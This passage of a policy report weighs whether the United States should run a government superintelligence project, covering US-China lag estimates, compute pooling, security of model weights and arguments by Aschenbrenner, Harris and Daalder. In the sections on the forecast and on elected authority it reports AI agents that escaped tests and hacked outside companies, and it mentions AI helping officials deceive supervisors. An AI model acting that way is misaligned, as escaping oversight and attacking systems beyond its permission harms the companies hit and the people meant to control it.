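Here A is algorithmic efficiency and T is the computing power used for training. Once A exceeds T, capability stops at T², however much the algorithms improve. A country with five times the computing power then has a ceiling 25 times higher, and a few months' head start in algorithms hardly matters. Few people expect AI to follow this formula exactly, but it shows why America's larger supply of chips may matter more than its head start of a few months.

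The cycle could also speed up some skills more than others. AI improves fastest where a computer can check the answer, as in programming and mathematics. If only such work sped up, AI might produce extraordinary hacking tools well before it produced a way to find submarines, which would need sensors, ships and trials at sea. The AI's owner could then do great damage without meeting the nuclear condition.

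### The lead over China

There is no agreed measure of the gap between American and Chinese AI, but several organisations have estimated it in months. They include Epoch AI and two government bodies that test models, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* quotes DeepSeek's published estimate for its own V4 model. The most recent estimate, from 16 October 2026, is in Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*.

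| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Chinese and American models | 7 months on average, from 4 to 14 |
| CAISI, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and the frontier | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek, 2026 | Its own V4 and the frontier | 3 to 6 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open-weight and closed models | 4 months |
| UK AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese models and the frontier, on cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
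| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open-weight and closed models, on cyber tasks only | 6 to 7 months |

The May and October figures compare models that anyone can download with those that are closed. They also compare countries indirectly, because Chinese companies publish many of the best open models. For example, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.6 scored 151.6 on the index in April 2026, less than Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored five months earlier.

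The estimates differ partly because their methods do. Epoch's May estimate puts open models four months, or 8 points, behind. At 14 points a year, the frontier takes about seven months to rise 8 points, so converting the score gap into time gives a longer lag than counting the months directly. The choice of tests also matters. *How far behind are open models* compares public tests with private ones, which developers cannot prepare for, and finds that public tests may understate the gap by almost half. It also warns that private tests can overstate the gap, because some testers run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which can make the models perform worse.

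Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026) covers Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which puts the best Chinese model's test score only 2.7% behind that of the best American one. This gap can be consistent with these estimates of a lag in months, because the leading scores on a test tend to be close together.

Together, the estimates support an American lead of roughly four to eight months in released models. Companies test unreleased models internally, so the true lead could be longer or shorter. China may not be catching up. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, performed significantly below the newest frontier models at cyber tasks. The Council on Foreign Relations suggests that the gap may be growing because American companies use AI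 to build their next models.

If AI capability doubles every four months, a lead of four to eight months makes the leader's AI two to four times as capable as its rival's. That advantage could matter a good deal in a war but is unlikely to neutralise a nuclear arsenal. If capability doubles every month, the same lead makes the leader's AI 16 to 256 times as capable. Today's lead would therefore be decisive only if the research cycle became much stronger than Cunningham and colleagues now estimate.

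### The diffusion argument

In *Engines of Power* (2023), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding and the AI governance researcher Allan Dafoe give a different account of how technology changes power. They study general-purpose technologies, such as the steam engine, electricity and the computer, which find uses across the whole economy and lead to further inventions. They argue that the military effects of such technologies are broad, slow and mostly indirect. In their view, the advantage goes to the country that spreads the technology through its industry, even if another country invented it or has the best version.

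A general-purpose technology is of little use without other changes to support it. The first public power stations opened in the early 1880s, but in 1900 electric motors still supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and reaching half took about another twenty years. Owners had built their factories around a central steam engine that drove every machine through belts and shafts. Replacing the engine with one large electric motor saved little. The big gains came when owners gave each machine its own motor and arranged the factory around the flow of work, which required new buildings, trained electricians and a reliable grid.

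Armed forces came to depend on electricity for radio, submarines and the aluminium in aircraft, and the Manhattan Project used huge amounts of it to enrich uranium, but no state ever monopolised it. Scientists published the principles, companies sold generators abroad, and any country with coal or a fast river could produce its own power. The several countries with large electrical industries gained the most militarily. If AI follows the same course, having a model a few months behind the best American one would put Beijing at little disadvantage, and China's many factories might matter more than the ranking of its laboratories. Chinese policymakers, who according to Chan's testimony want practical uses of AI more than AGI, would then have a sound strategy.

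The slow spread of AI so far supports Ding and Dafoe. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives. Nine in ten reported that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years, even though models improved greatly in that time.

But a superintelligence, unlike electricity, could itself do much of the work that slowed the spread of earlier technologies, such as redesigning factories, writing software, training staff and planning supply chains. People who accept the premise can reasonably argue that Ding and Dafoe's history covers tools that people had to learn to use, whereas superintelligence would be more like a very large and very able workforce. In a 2023 survey that Rendall and colleagues discuss, more than half of the AI researchers thought there was at least a 50% chance that technological progress would become over ten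 times faster within five years of AI outperforming people at most tasks.

Sceptics answer that even brilliant designs have to go through procurement and production. A missile defence needs factories, launch sites and tests, which take time no matter who designed it. This answer is persuasive for anything physical but much weaker for cyberattacks, which travel over existing networks. The comparison with electricity also fails in one respect, because governments can restrict the supply of the most advanced AI chips in a way that nobody could restrict copper wire and coal. A few companies make these chips, a large share of them in Taiwan, and the ability to restrict supply helps a would-be monopolist.

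### If the premise is false

If the first superintelligence did not give a decisive advantage, coming second would be harmful but not fatal, and the case for a crash project would weaken. If China reached superintelligence four months before the United States, the United States would have its own before China could do much with it. A government that accepted Ding and Dafoe's argument would put its money into power lines, training and the use of AI in industry and the armed forces, and a single secret laboratory would do little to help with these. A long-term lead would still be worth having, as it was in electrical engineering, but competition between companies is a familiar way to get one.

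The danger of a domestic monopoly would shrink for the same reasons. If power comes from spreading AI widely, a government that owns the best model still depends on the firms and workers who use AI. Companies and universities with models a few months older could check officials' claims and defend their own systems.

If the first superintelligence were not decisive, the fear of one country dominating the other would shrink more than the fear of a government dominating its own citizens. Anyone using superintelligence to dominate China would have to overcome a nuclear arsenal and a large rival industry, whereas the obstacles to dominating Americans are courts, a legislature and officials who might refuse orders. An AI that could not find China's nuclear-armed submarines might still be able to watch a whole population for a government that already commands the police and the army. Someone who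 opposes a state monopoly can therefore doubt that the first superintelligence would be decisive and still be worried, but the argument for a crash project depends much more heavily on that premise.

In the invented example from the comparison of four outcomes, a Chinese lead counted as 100 units of harm, and a government project was worthwhile only if American state dominance counted as less than about 35. If a less decisive lead reduced every harm in the same proportion, the two arrangements would keep their ranking and the choice would matter less. But if only the harm of a Chinese lead fell, to 30 units, because China could no longer dictate to a nuclear-armed America, the limit would drop to about 22.

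## The case for a government project against an authoritarian rival

The best-known case for a government project starts from the belief that the first superintelligence would be decisive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, made it in *Situational Awareness* in June 2024, five months before the Commission sent its advice to Congress. He argues in the section *The Free World Must Prevail* that the United States must stay ahead of China, and in *The Project* that the government must take charge of the work.

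### Aschenbrenner's argument

Together the two essays rest on six premises:

1. Superintelligence gives its holder a decisive military advantage, even over a country with nuclear weapons.
2. China can compete for it.
3. If an authoritarian state won, its rule could be permanent.
4. Private companies cannot keep their work from Chinese intelligence.
5. No chief executive should command a weapon this powerful.
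6. Constitutional checks have restrained the American government for more than two centuries and would restrain it here too.

Aschenbrenner concludes that the state must run the final stage of developing superintelligence. The leading laboratories would merge, more or less voluntarily, and a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The companies might keep their shareholders and work for the Pentagon much as Boeing and Lockheed Martin do. Once the danger had passed, they could return to developing civilian uses. Congress knew little about the wartime atomic project, so he suggests that the Senate confirm the officials in charge of this one.

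Aschenbrenner uses the 1991 Gulf War to show what a technological lead can do. The American-led coalition defeated Iraq, which had the world's fourth-largest army, in a 100-hour ground war. The coalition lost 292 people and 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. He puts the coalition's technological lead at 20 to 30 years. If superintelligence made military technology advance ten times faster, a lead of two or three years would reproduce that gap. But the present American lead of roughly four to eight months would equal only three to seven years of ordinary progress, and China, unlike Iraq, has nuclear weapons. Aschenbrenner thinks a few months could be enough if AI research accelerated very suddenly.

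His case that China can compete has held up fairly well. He noted in 2024 that Chinese factories could make chips of the same generation as Nvidia's A100, and that in a decade China had added about as much generating capacity as the United States has in total. He expected American laboratories to have better algorithms but to lose them to spies, which would let China catch up. By late 2026 Chinese developers were close behind but hadn't caught up.

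The premise that authoritarian rule could become permanent depends on machines replacing a dictator's soldiers and police, who may one day refuse to shoot. With superintelligence, robots could do the policing, AI systems could check every citizen for disloyalty, and an army of machines would never mutiny. Coups and revolts would no longer threaten the ruler, although he would still die and leave a succession to fight over.

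China's government could make its rule permanent without winning the race. If it reached superintelligence a year after the Americans, it could still use the technology to police its own population. But it would have to win, or at least get well ahead, to impose its will on other countries. An American lead therefore protects Americans from Chinese coercion, but it doesn't protect people in China from their own government unless the US government uses the lead to change how China is governed.

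Aschenbrenner compares leaving superintelligence with a company to giving Elon Musk final command of the nuclear arsenal. He adds that once AI does most of a laboratory's work, a chief executive who wanted to overthrow the government wouldn't need his employees' help. He also distrusts the laboratories' special governance arrangements, which he says collapsed the first time anyone tested them. He presumably means OpenAI's board, which dismissed Sam Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days.

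He trusts the government more because the armed forces could already seize power and have not done so. Courts, laws and generals who would refuse an illegal order restrain the military, and nobody has tried to counterbalance it by giving companies nuclear weapons. This is a good point about the past, but machines that can replace a company's employees or a dictator's soldiers can also replace American officers, so it is uncertain whether the remaining checks would hold.

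### The forecast so far

Aschenbrenner's main claim, which he calls a forecast, is that some form of government project will exist by 2027 or 2028, whether or not it is a good idea. He expected the mood in Washington to turn sombre around 2026 or 2027, after AI had done something frightening, such as hacking critical systems by itself.

In July 2026 more than a thousand OpenAI agents hacked outside companies, and over 1,300 employees of frontier developers then signed a letter asking the industry to slow down, according to Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026). However, alarmed politicians mostly want to slow or stop work on superintelligence rather than start a national effort to build it. For example, Representative Yassamin Ansari of Arizona wants Congress to pause advanced AI development and ban superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race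 Grow* reports.

The White House has not started a project either. Trump's Super Intelligence Force is the closest thing to a headquarters for one, but it will not operate as a research laboratory, according to Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?*. The companies that signed the Accord have promised to have its internal teams and outside auditors in place by the end of 2026, and want its oversight committee to meet by 31 January 2027, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?* (2026). Aschenbrenner expected Congress to spend trillions of dollars on chips and power. Instead, several developers have pledged computing worth $2.4 billion to the government's Genesis Mission.

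The government has done more to guard the AI industry than to run it. On 5 November the Justice Department announced a task force to coordinate its AI cases and protect American AI from misuse by foreign states and criminals. The law firm Bracewell writes in *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) that the task force's impact remains to be seen.

Aschenbrenner's forecast still has two years to run. A slow start doesn't refute it, because he thought the US government would probably respond as it did to Covid, when officials did little for weeks and then shut down the country. But by December 2026 the laboratories had not merged, and officials were discussing the use of auditors.

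### A plan for the project

Aschenbrenner left the design of the project for later. The brothers Jeremie and Edouard Harris, of the consultancy Gladstone AI, spent a year working on it and interviewed more than 100 people, including special forces operators, AI researchers and constitutional lawyers. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) describes America's frontier laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning the Chinese Communist Party has spies or hackers inside all of them.

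A former OpenAI researcher described two security flaws that the company had left open for months. One gave access to the weights of its most valuable model, and the other would have let any employee copy weights out of the company undetected. A senior researcher at a leading American laboratory estimated that well over half the research staff were born abroad and that many were Chinese nationals. Chinese intelligence can pressure these researchers through their relatives, whatever their own loyalties.

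The brothers also toured a data centre with former special forces operators, who found a way to disable a $2 billion site for at least six months at a cost of $20,000 to $30,000. That flaw would be cheap to fix. The Chinese parts in data centres' electrical equipment are harder to replace, and some have no other supplier.

Harris and Harris think that Beijing may at times know more about OpenAI's progress than Washington does, because Chinese agencies can spy on American companies and American agencies are not allowed to. On this view, America has no real lead to protect until it secures the laboratories, and faster progress before then would help China at least as much as it would help the United States.

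Outsiders can't check most of these claims, because Harris and Harris kept their interviewees anonymous and blacked out many passages. There is also some evidence against the boldest assumption they recommend, that the Chinese government knows every algorithmic secret of the American laboratories and has passed them to Chinese companies. Those companies are still behind, so either the thefts are less complete than that or the companies lack the chips to use what they have learned. But the gap doesn't rule out the worst case Harris and Harris describe, in which China waits until an American company is close to superintelligence, then copies its work and sabotages its data centres.

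A criminal case from October 2026 shows that insiders are a danger, though not that China is behind them. The FBI charged an OpenAI employee, a Saudi national, with hiding an audio recorder behind a television in an executive conference room. According to Asianet Newsable's *Corporate, State Espionage Are 'Realities' Of The AI Race*, Clayton cited the case as evidence of how far people will go to overtake the United States, but he did not call it state-sponsored.

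The brothers propose a public-private partnership under the Department of Energy. Most of the specialists they interviewed, including people inside the government, doubted that officials could run such fast-moving research day to day. The department would instead supervise the project, closely monitoring its security, whether its AI systems remained under control, and who could give them orders. The plan centralizes the laboratories more than it nationalizes them.

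Private investors would keep paying for more capable models and would profit from any that the project could safely sell. The government would pay for security, oversight and control research, which earn investors little. They would share the cost because it is so large. Large cloud companies planned to spend about $300 billion on infrastructure in 2025, equal to nearly a fifth of the federal government's discretionary budget.

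Early studies suggested that nobody could bring an existing data centre up to the required standard, so the project would need a new one, probably far from any city. Intelligence agencies would disrupt rival laboratories from the start to delay China's programme. Every expert the brothers asked agreed that China would notice a project that used so much electricity. That electricity use also makes it unlikely that Aschenbrenner's project already exists in secret.

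Harris and Harris differ most from Aschenbrenner over the Constitution. Aschenbrenner cites the strength of American institutions as a reason to trust a state project, but Harris and Harris write that checks and balances "simply fall apart in the face of superintelligence". They warn that a political appointee who happened to oversee the project for four years might hold more power than any leader in history, and that a persuasive AI could help the people in charge deceive their supervisors. In their view, good security makes the danger worse because fewer people know what is going on.

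Some supporters of a government project want safeguards in place before the project needs them, such as independent approval for major decisions and oversight staff who talk directly to researchers. They admit that nobody has designed oversight for anything like this, but they support a project anyway, partly because a superintelligence under Xi Jinping would have no democratic checks. That is a good reason to prefer an American project to a Chinese one, but a weaker reason to prefer it to several American companies under public regulation.

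### Weapons under elected authority

Ivo Daalder, a former US ambassador to NATO, makes a case for government ownership that doesn't depend on rivalry with China. He wrote *We Don't Let Companies Own Nuclear Weapons. Why AI?* in the summer of 2026, just after OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had escaped from tests and attacked real companies. Daalder argues that no country lets a private company own or sell nuclear weapons, and Amodei himself has compared the most powerful AI to weaponizable nuclear material. If the comparison is right, Daalder reasons, the state should own AI as well as control it.

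This argument is about legitimacy. Even if China gave up AI tomorrow, a company with superintelligence would still have a weapon that no voter had authorised it to hold. The journalist Spencer Ackerman makes a similar argument from the left in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), where he says that a weapon of mass destruction cannot stay in the hands of oligarchs. When readers thought he wanted to rescue the companies' owners, he clarified in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026) that he wanted to expropriate them.

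The principle that weapons of this power belong under elected authority is hard to reject, but an elected government can keep a weapon out of private hands without building its own, by banning it for everyone in the country. President Nixon ended the American biological weapons programme in 1969, and Congress later made it a crime for anyone to possess such weapons. The United States finished destroying its declared chemical weapons in 2023, and it also bars American companies from making them.

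Legitimacy therefore supports a ban on superintelligence as much as it supports a government project. Supporters of a project need a further reason to build superintelligence, usually that China might build it first. The legitimacy argument depends on China when it is used to justify a project, though not when it is used against companies.

Elected authority includes Congress as well as the president, and Congress exercises it when it passes a law that licenses private developers and lets inspectors into their laboratories. Voters might have more say over a private company that works under a public law than over a secret programme that most of their representatives don't know exists.

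The nuclear comparison has another weakness. Private American companies own and run nuclear power stations under licence, while the government alone holds the warheads. That division works because power stations and warheads are separate machines. A superintelligence that designs medicines could probably design weapons with the same weights, so a government could not separate the two uses by leaving one system with a company and keeping another for itself. It would have to control what people did with the model. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) argues that nuclear analogies are misdirecting AI policy.

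Daalder admires the international system of nuclear inspection, which assumes that the technology is too dangerous to leave to one nation's judgement. He also raises the idea of the European Union buying Anthropic, though that would be harder now that the company has sold shares to the public. He does not ask for an American project to race China. Such a project would answer at best to American voters, and about 96% of the world's people live outside the United States.

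### Dominance or parity

People who want America to "win" may want it to dominate China or only to have a lead, which may not be large enough to dominate anyone. Under parity, neither country would be ahead.

Amodei argued for something close to dominance in *Machines of Loving Grace*, an essay from October 2024. He proposed that a coalition of democracies secure the supply of AI chips, keep them from its adversaries and use AI to gain "robust military superiority". The coalition would share the benefits of AI with countries that supported it, so that its rivals would eventually find it better to accept the same bargain than to keep competing. He did not say that the government had to build the AI, so a person can want democracies to dominate and still want private companies to build it.

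Aschenbrenner wants a similar coalition, partly because allies would provide a check on how the United States used superintelligence. His model is the Quebec Agreement of 1943, in which Churchill and Roosevelt promised not to use atomic weapons against each other, or against anyone else without mutual consent. The precedent is discouraging, because Britain's check on the United States lasted only as long as Washington found Britain useful. Britain consented to the use of the bomb against Japan in July 1945. A year later Congress, most of whose members did not know about the secret agreement, passed a law that stopped the sharing of nuclear information, and by early 1948 Britain had given up its veto.

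American officials now talk mostly about superiority. In November 2026 the Pentagon renamed its AI office the Super Intelligence Office, and its head, Cameron Stanley, described its mission as ensuring "decisive military superiority across every domain", according to ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office*. Military officials often use such language, and the office works largely on data platforms and AI tools for staff, but no official who wanted parity would describe the mission that way.

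Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence and head of the Super Intelligence Force, told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high" (reproduced in Townhall, 2026). He thinks that coming second would increase both known and unknown risks, especially from adversaries, and that being first would leave America better placed to deal with them. He later told CNBC that the country must also stay ahead of Russia, Iran and North Korea. He rejects halting development as a strategy for Americans, according to Népszava's *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét*, a Hungarian report of a CNBC interview.

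Clayton has not said how large a lead the country needs, or whether the government or the companies should achieve it. His position is compatible with private development, which his Force currently oversees. It also leaves out the dangers that a leading country creates for itself. The agents that hacked outside companies in July belonged to one of the leading American developers, and being ahead of China did not prevent the attack.

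Defending liberal democracy where it already exists does not require dominance. Americans can keep their elections and courts as long as China cannot coerce them. They can prevent that coercion if their defences hold and China would suffer badly for attacking. Freeing people in China from a permanent dictatorship might require dominance, but a voter could support a programme to defend America without supporting this much more ambitious goal.

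A better argument for a large lead is that it gives the leader time to make its AI safe. Aschenbrenner imagines that the leader might have to stop for six months during rapid progress to make sure its AI was under control. A country eight months ahead could do this and still be two months ahead, while a country four months ahead would end up two months behind. This is a reason to want a lead early on, but a leader that used it up this way would end up close to parity with its rival.

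Parity may also be hard to maintain. If capability doubled every month, a country that fell three months behind would face AI eight times as capable as its own. A government that aimed for exact parity and underestimated China's progress could end up dominated, so a cautious government would want to stay somewhat ahead. But Chinese officials can make the same calculation, and they might treat an American lead as a threat.

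The two countries could try to agree on parity, but many Americans in the debate dismiss the idea. Aschenbrenner calls a safety treaty fanciful because either side could gain so much by breaking it. No national security professional who spoke to Harris and Harris took cooperation with China or Russia seriously, although the brothers think tamper-proof monitoring on chips might eventually make it possible. Trump said on 29 September that he did not want to work with Xi on governing AI, according to Cybernews' *Clayton put in charge of super intelligence task force*. But the United States and the Soviet Union reached nuclear parity without trusting each other at the start. Both sought superiority, and they signed treaties to limit their long-range missiles only after each had found that it could not achieve it.

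A modest lead is easier to justify than dominance. It protects the United States against its own misjudgements and allows some time for safety work, without requiring the rest of the world to trust every future president. Private companies had given the country roughly this kind of lead by the end of 2026.

### Why the state would have to run it

Even if America must lead and the laboratories are as badly guarded as Harris and Harris believe, it doesn't follow that the government should run the project, because it could guard the companies instead.

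| What leadership requires | How the government could provide it without a state project |
|---|---|
| Trustworthy staff | A legal basis for strict background checks by the companies |
| Warning of foreign spies | Regular intelligence briefings and official tests of the companies' defences |
| Safe data centres | Compulsory security standards, with federal protection in an emergency |
| Public control of military use | A law against using a model as a weapon except under government orders |
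| Time for safety work | A regulator that can delay all American developers at once |
| Fast decisions in a crisis | Emergency powers that Congress defines in advance |

Nuclear power already works partly like this. Private companies own many American reactors, and federal rules require them to keep armed guards who can repel an attack. Harris and Harris themselves want the National Security Agency to help defend all the frontier laboratories now, whether or not a national project follows. State ownership would not guarantee secrecy, since Soviet spies got into the original Manhattan Project.

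But strong security conflicts with selling a product. Harris and Harris want superintelligence protected at the highest level of an existing security standard, which includes storing a model's weights on a completely isolated network. A company can hardly do that with a model it sells over the internet to millions of people. It could build the model in a sealed facility and work only for the government, as companies do with secret aircraft, but then it could not refuse its only customer and survive. By that test, the government would have softly nationalized the company, regardless of who owned its shares.

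The case for a state project gets stronger as the required level of security rises. Companies can stay independent if background checks, better software and guarded buildings are enough, but if the most capable models must be kept in isolation, a well-guarded company differs little from a government project. A government could limit the damage to private development by isolating only the models that could help produce superintelligence and leaving older ones on the market.

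Aschenbrenner also favors a state project because he doubts that regulators could keep up if the situation changed every week, a problem that better security would not solve. Suppose that tests of a new model gave ambiguous signs of danger while intelligence reports indicated that China had stolen the previous one. Someone would have to decide whether to delay the next training run by three months. The company would understand the tests and would lose money by waiting, but only officials would have the intelligence reports, and they might not understand the tests.

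One organisation with both kinds of knowledge could decide faster. But a company and the government could also put cleared staff in the same room and agree beforehand who decides. This joint crisis team would need authority over a few decisions for a limited time, far less than the power to run every frontier laboratory in the country. Aschenbrenner's argument requires that larger power only if the crisis lasts for years, or if merging the laboratories would itself help America stay ahead.

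## Whether one project would widen the American lead

A project that merged the American laboratories would have more chips than any single company, which would speed it up, but it would also have more bureaucracy and no domestic rival, which would probably slow it down. China might merge its own laboratories in response, and Chinese spies would have one large target instead of several smaller ones.

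Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson discuss these effects in Forethought's research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024, updated March 2025). They also count shutting down all but the leading project as centralizing, and by "western" they mostly mean American. They do not quantify the effects, but other researchers have estimated some of them.

### Pooling computing power

Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an “AI Manhattan Project” get?*, worked out for Epoch AI how much computing power a national project could gather. They started with money. The Manhattan Project cost 0.4% of American GDP in its peak year and the Apollo programme about 0.8%, which would be $122 billion and $244 billion a year today. To turn money into a training run, they used roughly this sum:

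size of the run = money spent on chips × operations per second per dollar × length of the run × share of the chips' capacity in use

Three years of Apollo-level spending would buy a 100-day training run of about 1.2 × 10²⁹ operations. A check based on Nvidia's projected American sales gives a higher figure of about 3 × 10²⁹, using the equivalent of 27 million H100s (a common AI chip). The final estimate is 2 × 10²⁹ operations by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the computation used to train GPT-4 and two years ahead of the trend.

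Company spending plans have since passed the budget in this estimate. Tom's Hardware put the 2026 capital spending plans of Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta at about $725 billion, three times the Apollo-level figure, although some of that is not for AI. Another $244 billion from Congress would help, but money is no longer the industry's main constraint.

Electricity supply is further from what the project would need. Berg and Ho calculated that 27 million chips on one site would need 7.4 gigawatts, more than New York City uses on average. They thought the government could supply this by giving the project first claim on power from planned gas plants. In September 2026 Epoch AI ranked xAI's Colossus 2 as the largest working AI data centre, at about 0.95 gigawatts, so the project would need a site with nearly eight times as much power by the end of 2027. It could split the training run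 across several sites, which would reduce the power needed at each but be harder to engineer.

The government's distinctive contribution would be to put the companies' chips under one management. Berg and Ho estimate that this alone would give the largest project four to five times as much computing power, which is about a year's growth. A year's growth in chips is worth less than a year of AI progress, however, because algorithms improve too. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, report that training computation has grown about fivefold a year and that better algorithms add roughly another threefold. If both count equally, multiplying the chips by 4.5 saves:

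ln 4.5 ÷ ln (5 × 3) ≈ 0.56 years, or between six and seven months

That figure is rough and probably too high, and the gain would happen only once. The companies use many of their chips to serve customers, whose payments help to buy more chips. The leading company may also acquire a larger share of the chips without a merger, which would leave less to pool. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* projects that the leading company's share of the world's AI computing power will grow about fourfold by December 2027. Some work also has to happen in sequence, however many chips a project has, such as the trial runs that Berg and Ho mention developers making before a very large one.

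### Delays from the merger itself

The project would have to combine several companies' software and vet their staff before it gained anything from pooling their resources. National security professionals told Harris and Harris that the ordinary process for Top Secret clearances is too slow, and an expert on background checks told them that it can miss a criminal record in one county if the person has since moved to another. Strict vetting would also exclude some of the best researchers. Congress often passes its budgets late, which can freeze a programme's funds, so Harris and Harris want the project to have money that does not expire at the end of the year.

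The loss of competition is harder to measure. In 2017 Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind today's language models, but OpenAI did more to find out what very large models could do. In a single project, the managers who doubted an idea would also control the chips needed to test it.

A large project can hedge against this. In 1942 the Army didn't know which way of making bomb material would work best, so it built plants for several. An AI project could likewise give rival teams their own chips, but each team would have only part of the pool. If the merger set the work back four months in all, pooling would leave a net gain of two or three months.

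### China's reply

China could cancel much of this gain by pooling its own chips. In a hypothetical case, the largest American developer has 15% of the world's AI computing power and the largest Chinese developer has 3%, a ratio of five to one. An American merger pooling 65% would raise the ratio to about 22 to one. If China then pooled 12%, the share AI 2027 projects for the whole country, the ratio would fall back to a little over five to one.

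Hadshar and Davidson think China might centralize more efficiently than the United States, which would shrink the American lead. Harris and Harris also think Beijing is better able to concentrate hardware and industry behind one project. They read a Chinese investment plan of one trillion yuan, worth about $275 billion in local purchasing power, as a possible first step towards a national superintelligence effort. They also cite reports that DeepSeek made some employees hand in their passports.

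But a reply can only speed China up if the country is holding something back, which it is if Chan is right that its officials are not aiming for AGI. Making AGI a higher priority would not remove the American export controls on chips, though, which DeepSeek's chief executive has named as the main limit on his company's progress. China could gain from a merger of its own, but probably only once, as the United States would.

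Hadshar and Davidson also expect that an American merger might provoke China to obstruct the work, for instance by blockading Taiwan to cut off the supply of chips. That would hurt both a merged project and separate companies.

### What a longer lead is for

A country usually races because it fears being overtaken, so speeding up early can let it slow down later. Hadshar and Davidson think the crucial period is between human-level AI and superintelligence, when safety work is especially valuable. A larger lead would let the United States pause for longer during that period without falling behind, as Aschenbrenner also argued.

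To use its lead this way, a government has to know how long the lead is and be willing to let it shrink. Hadshar and Davidson doubt that it would be willing. If Congress had funded a project to beat China, the officials running it would find it politically harder to stop, even with a larger lead than the companies would have had. Any report that China was closer than expected would be a reason to continue, and nobody could show the report was wrong until it was too late to matter.

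The Manhattan Project is a discouraging precedent because work continued at full speed after its original purpose was gone. Fear of a German bomb had started it, but in late 1944 American intelligence found that Germany would not have one in time. The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, for that reason. The others found a new purpose in the war with Japan, and people working on a project to beat China could also find a new reason to continue.

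A merger would do more to reduce racing inside the United States, since the companies would no longer compete with one another. The benefit depends on how badly they would behave without a merger. Regulators could slow all of them at once, as Amodei's proposed compulsory waiting period would, and Hadshar and Davidson point out that rivals sometimes compete to look more responsible. They check each other's models for faults and publish safety research. OpenAI's quick answer to Amodei's proposal may be an example of this competition, although a company gives up very little by making a proposal.

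### What a thief would take

China could also reduce the American lead by theft, most obviously of model weights. RAND (2024), an American research institute, interviewed 32 experts for a report on protecting them. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million, but somebody who stole its weights could have run it without the developer's restrictions for less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words).

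A frontier model's weights fill terabytes of storage, so a defender can slow their theft by limiting how fast data leaves the building. At one megabyte a second, copying two terabytes would take about 23 days, which gives the defender time to notice. RAND also advises keeping all copies on a few closely watched systems and letting fewer people read them.

The RAND report describes 38 ways of attacking model weights and defines five levels of security, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by the security firm Irregular, whose chief executive co-wrote the report. In *Security*, a talk for FAR.AI, the speaker explained that level 3 is meant to protect against criminal syndicates and disloyal insiders, and level 5 against a state that has made the weights a priority target. The speaker estimated that most frontier laboratories were between levels 2 and 3.

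In 2024 RAND considered it impossible to protect a model connected to the internet against the most capable states, and suggested that developing the missing defences could take about five years. Security specialists have since published a first version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, which sets requirements for AI data centres at security level 5, but data centres that meet it still have to be built. If superintelligence arrives before about 2029, the American developer may not have adequate protection under either government or private ownership.

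Ideas are harder to guard than model weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted 20 experts to study the theft of algorithmic insights, their term for techniques that make AI cheaper or more capable. These insights exist in code, documents, chat messages and researchers' memories. The experts thought that even weak attackers could often get them through people, including employees who talk too much. Current and former researchers told Harris and Harris that one such idea can make training ten times more efficient, and that one expert can explain it to another in ten minutes.

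A thief who steals a model's weights gets one finished model, but a stolen idea can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Applying the idea requires chips and engineers. China has the engineers but is short of chips, so a technique that saves computing power would be especially valuable there.

Merging the laboratories could make this kind of theft worse. Separate companies hide their methods from each other, so a spy in one learns only what that company knows and whatever its new recruits have brought with them. In a merged project, the same spy might learn the best ideas of all five. The project could divide its staff into sealed groups, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues recommend for any organisation with valuable insights. At higher levels of protection, this also means isolated buildings and limits on researchers' travel, and the work slows down.

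### One target or several

Hadshar and Davidson expect model weights to be harder to steal from a single project, other things being equal. It would have fewer systems to defend and more money for defending them, and it could draw on the government's best security. But a single project would also be a more valuable target. China might assign its best people to the theft, and might attack earlier, before the defences were ready. A project that grew very large could also end up with more staff and buildings to watch than the separate companies would have had.

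Having several companies to steal from makes a theft much more likely. Suppose five companies each have an 8% chance of having their model weights stolen. If the risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft is 1 − 0.92⁵, or about 34%. To get that down to 20%, each company would have to reduce its risk to about 4.4%. However, China gains little by stealing from the fifth-place company. If the best model is well protected and the second best is two months behind, a thief who steals the second best is still two months behind the leader. The US government could therefore concentrate its help on the two or three leading companies.

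Hadshar and Davidson see no reason in principle why the government couldn't secure several companies, though they add that they are not security experts. The government could easily share much of what it knows, such as warnings, tested software and building designs. Counterintelligence officers are scarcer, and five companies would compete for them. The companies also have to want protection. A former OpenAI researcher, speaking to Harris and Harris, guessed that OpenAI's leaders understood the danger and accepted it because they would face only a minor penalty for poor security but would lose their power if they fell behind. A legal standard with heavy penalties would give leaders more reason to improve security, provided that inspectors could tell whether a company met it.

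The government's security record is not very good either. In 2015 it disclosed that hackers had stolen the background-check files of more than 21 million people, including applicants for security clearances. Officials linked the hackers to China. A merged project would get better protection than an ordinary personnel office, but it would rely on the same clearance system.

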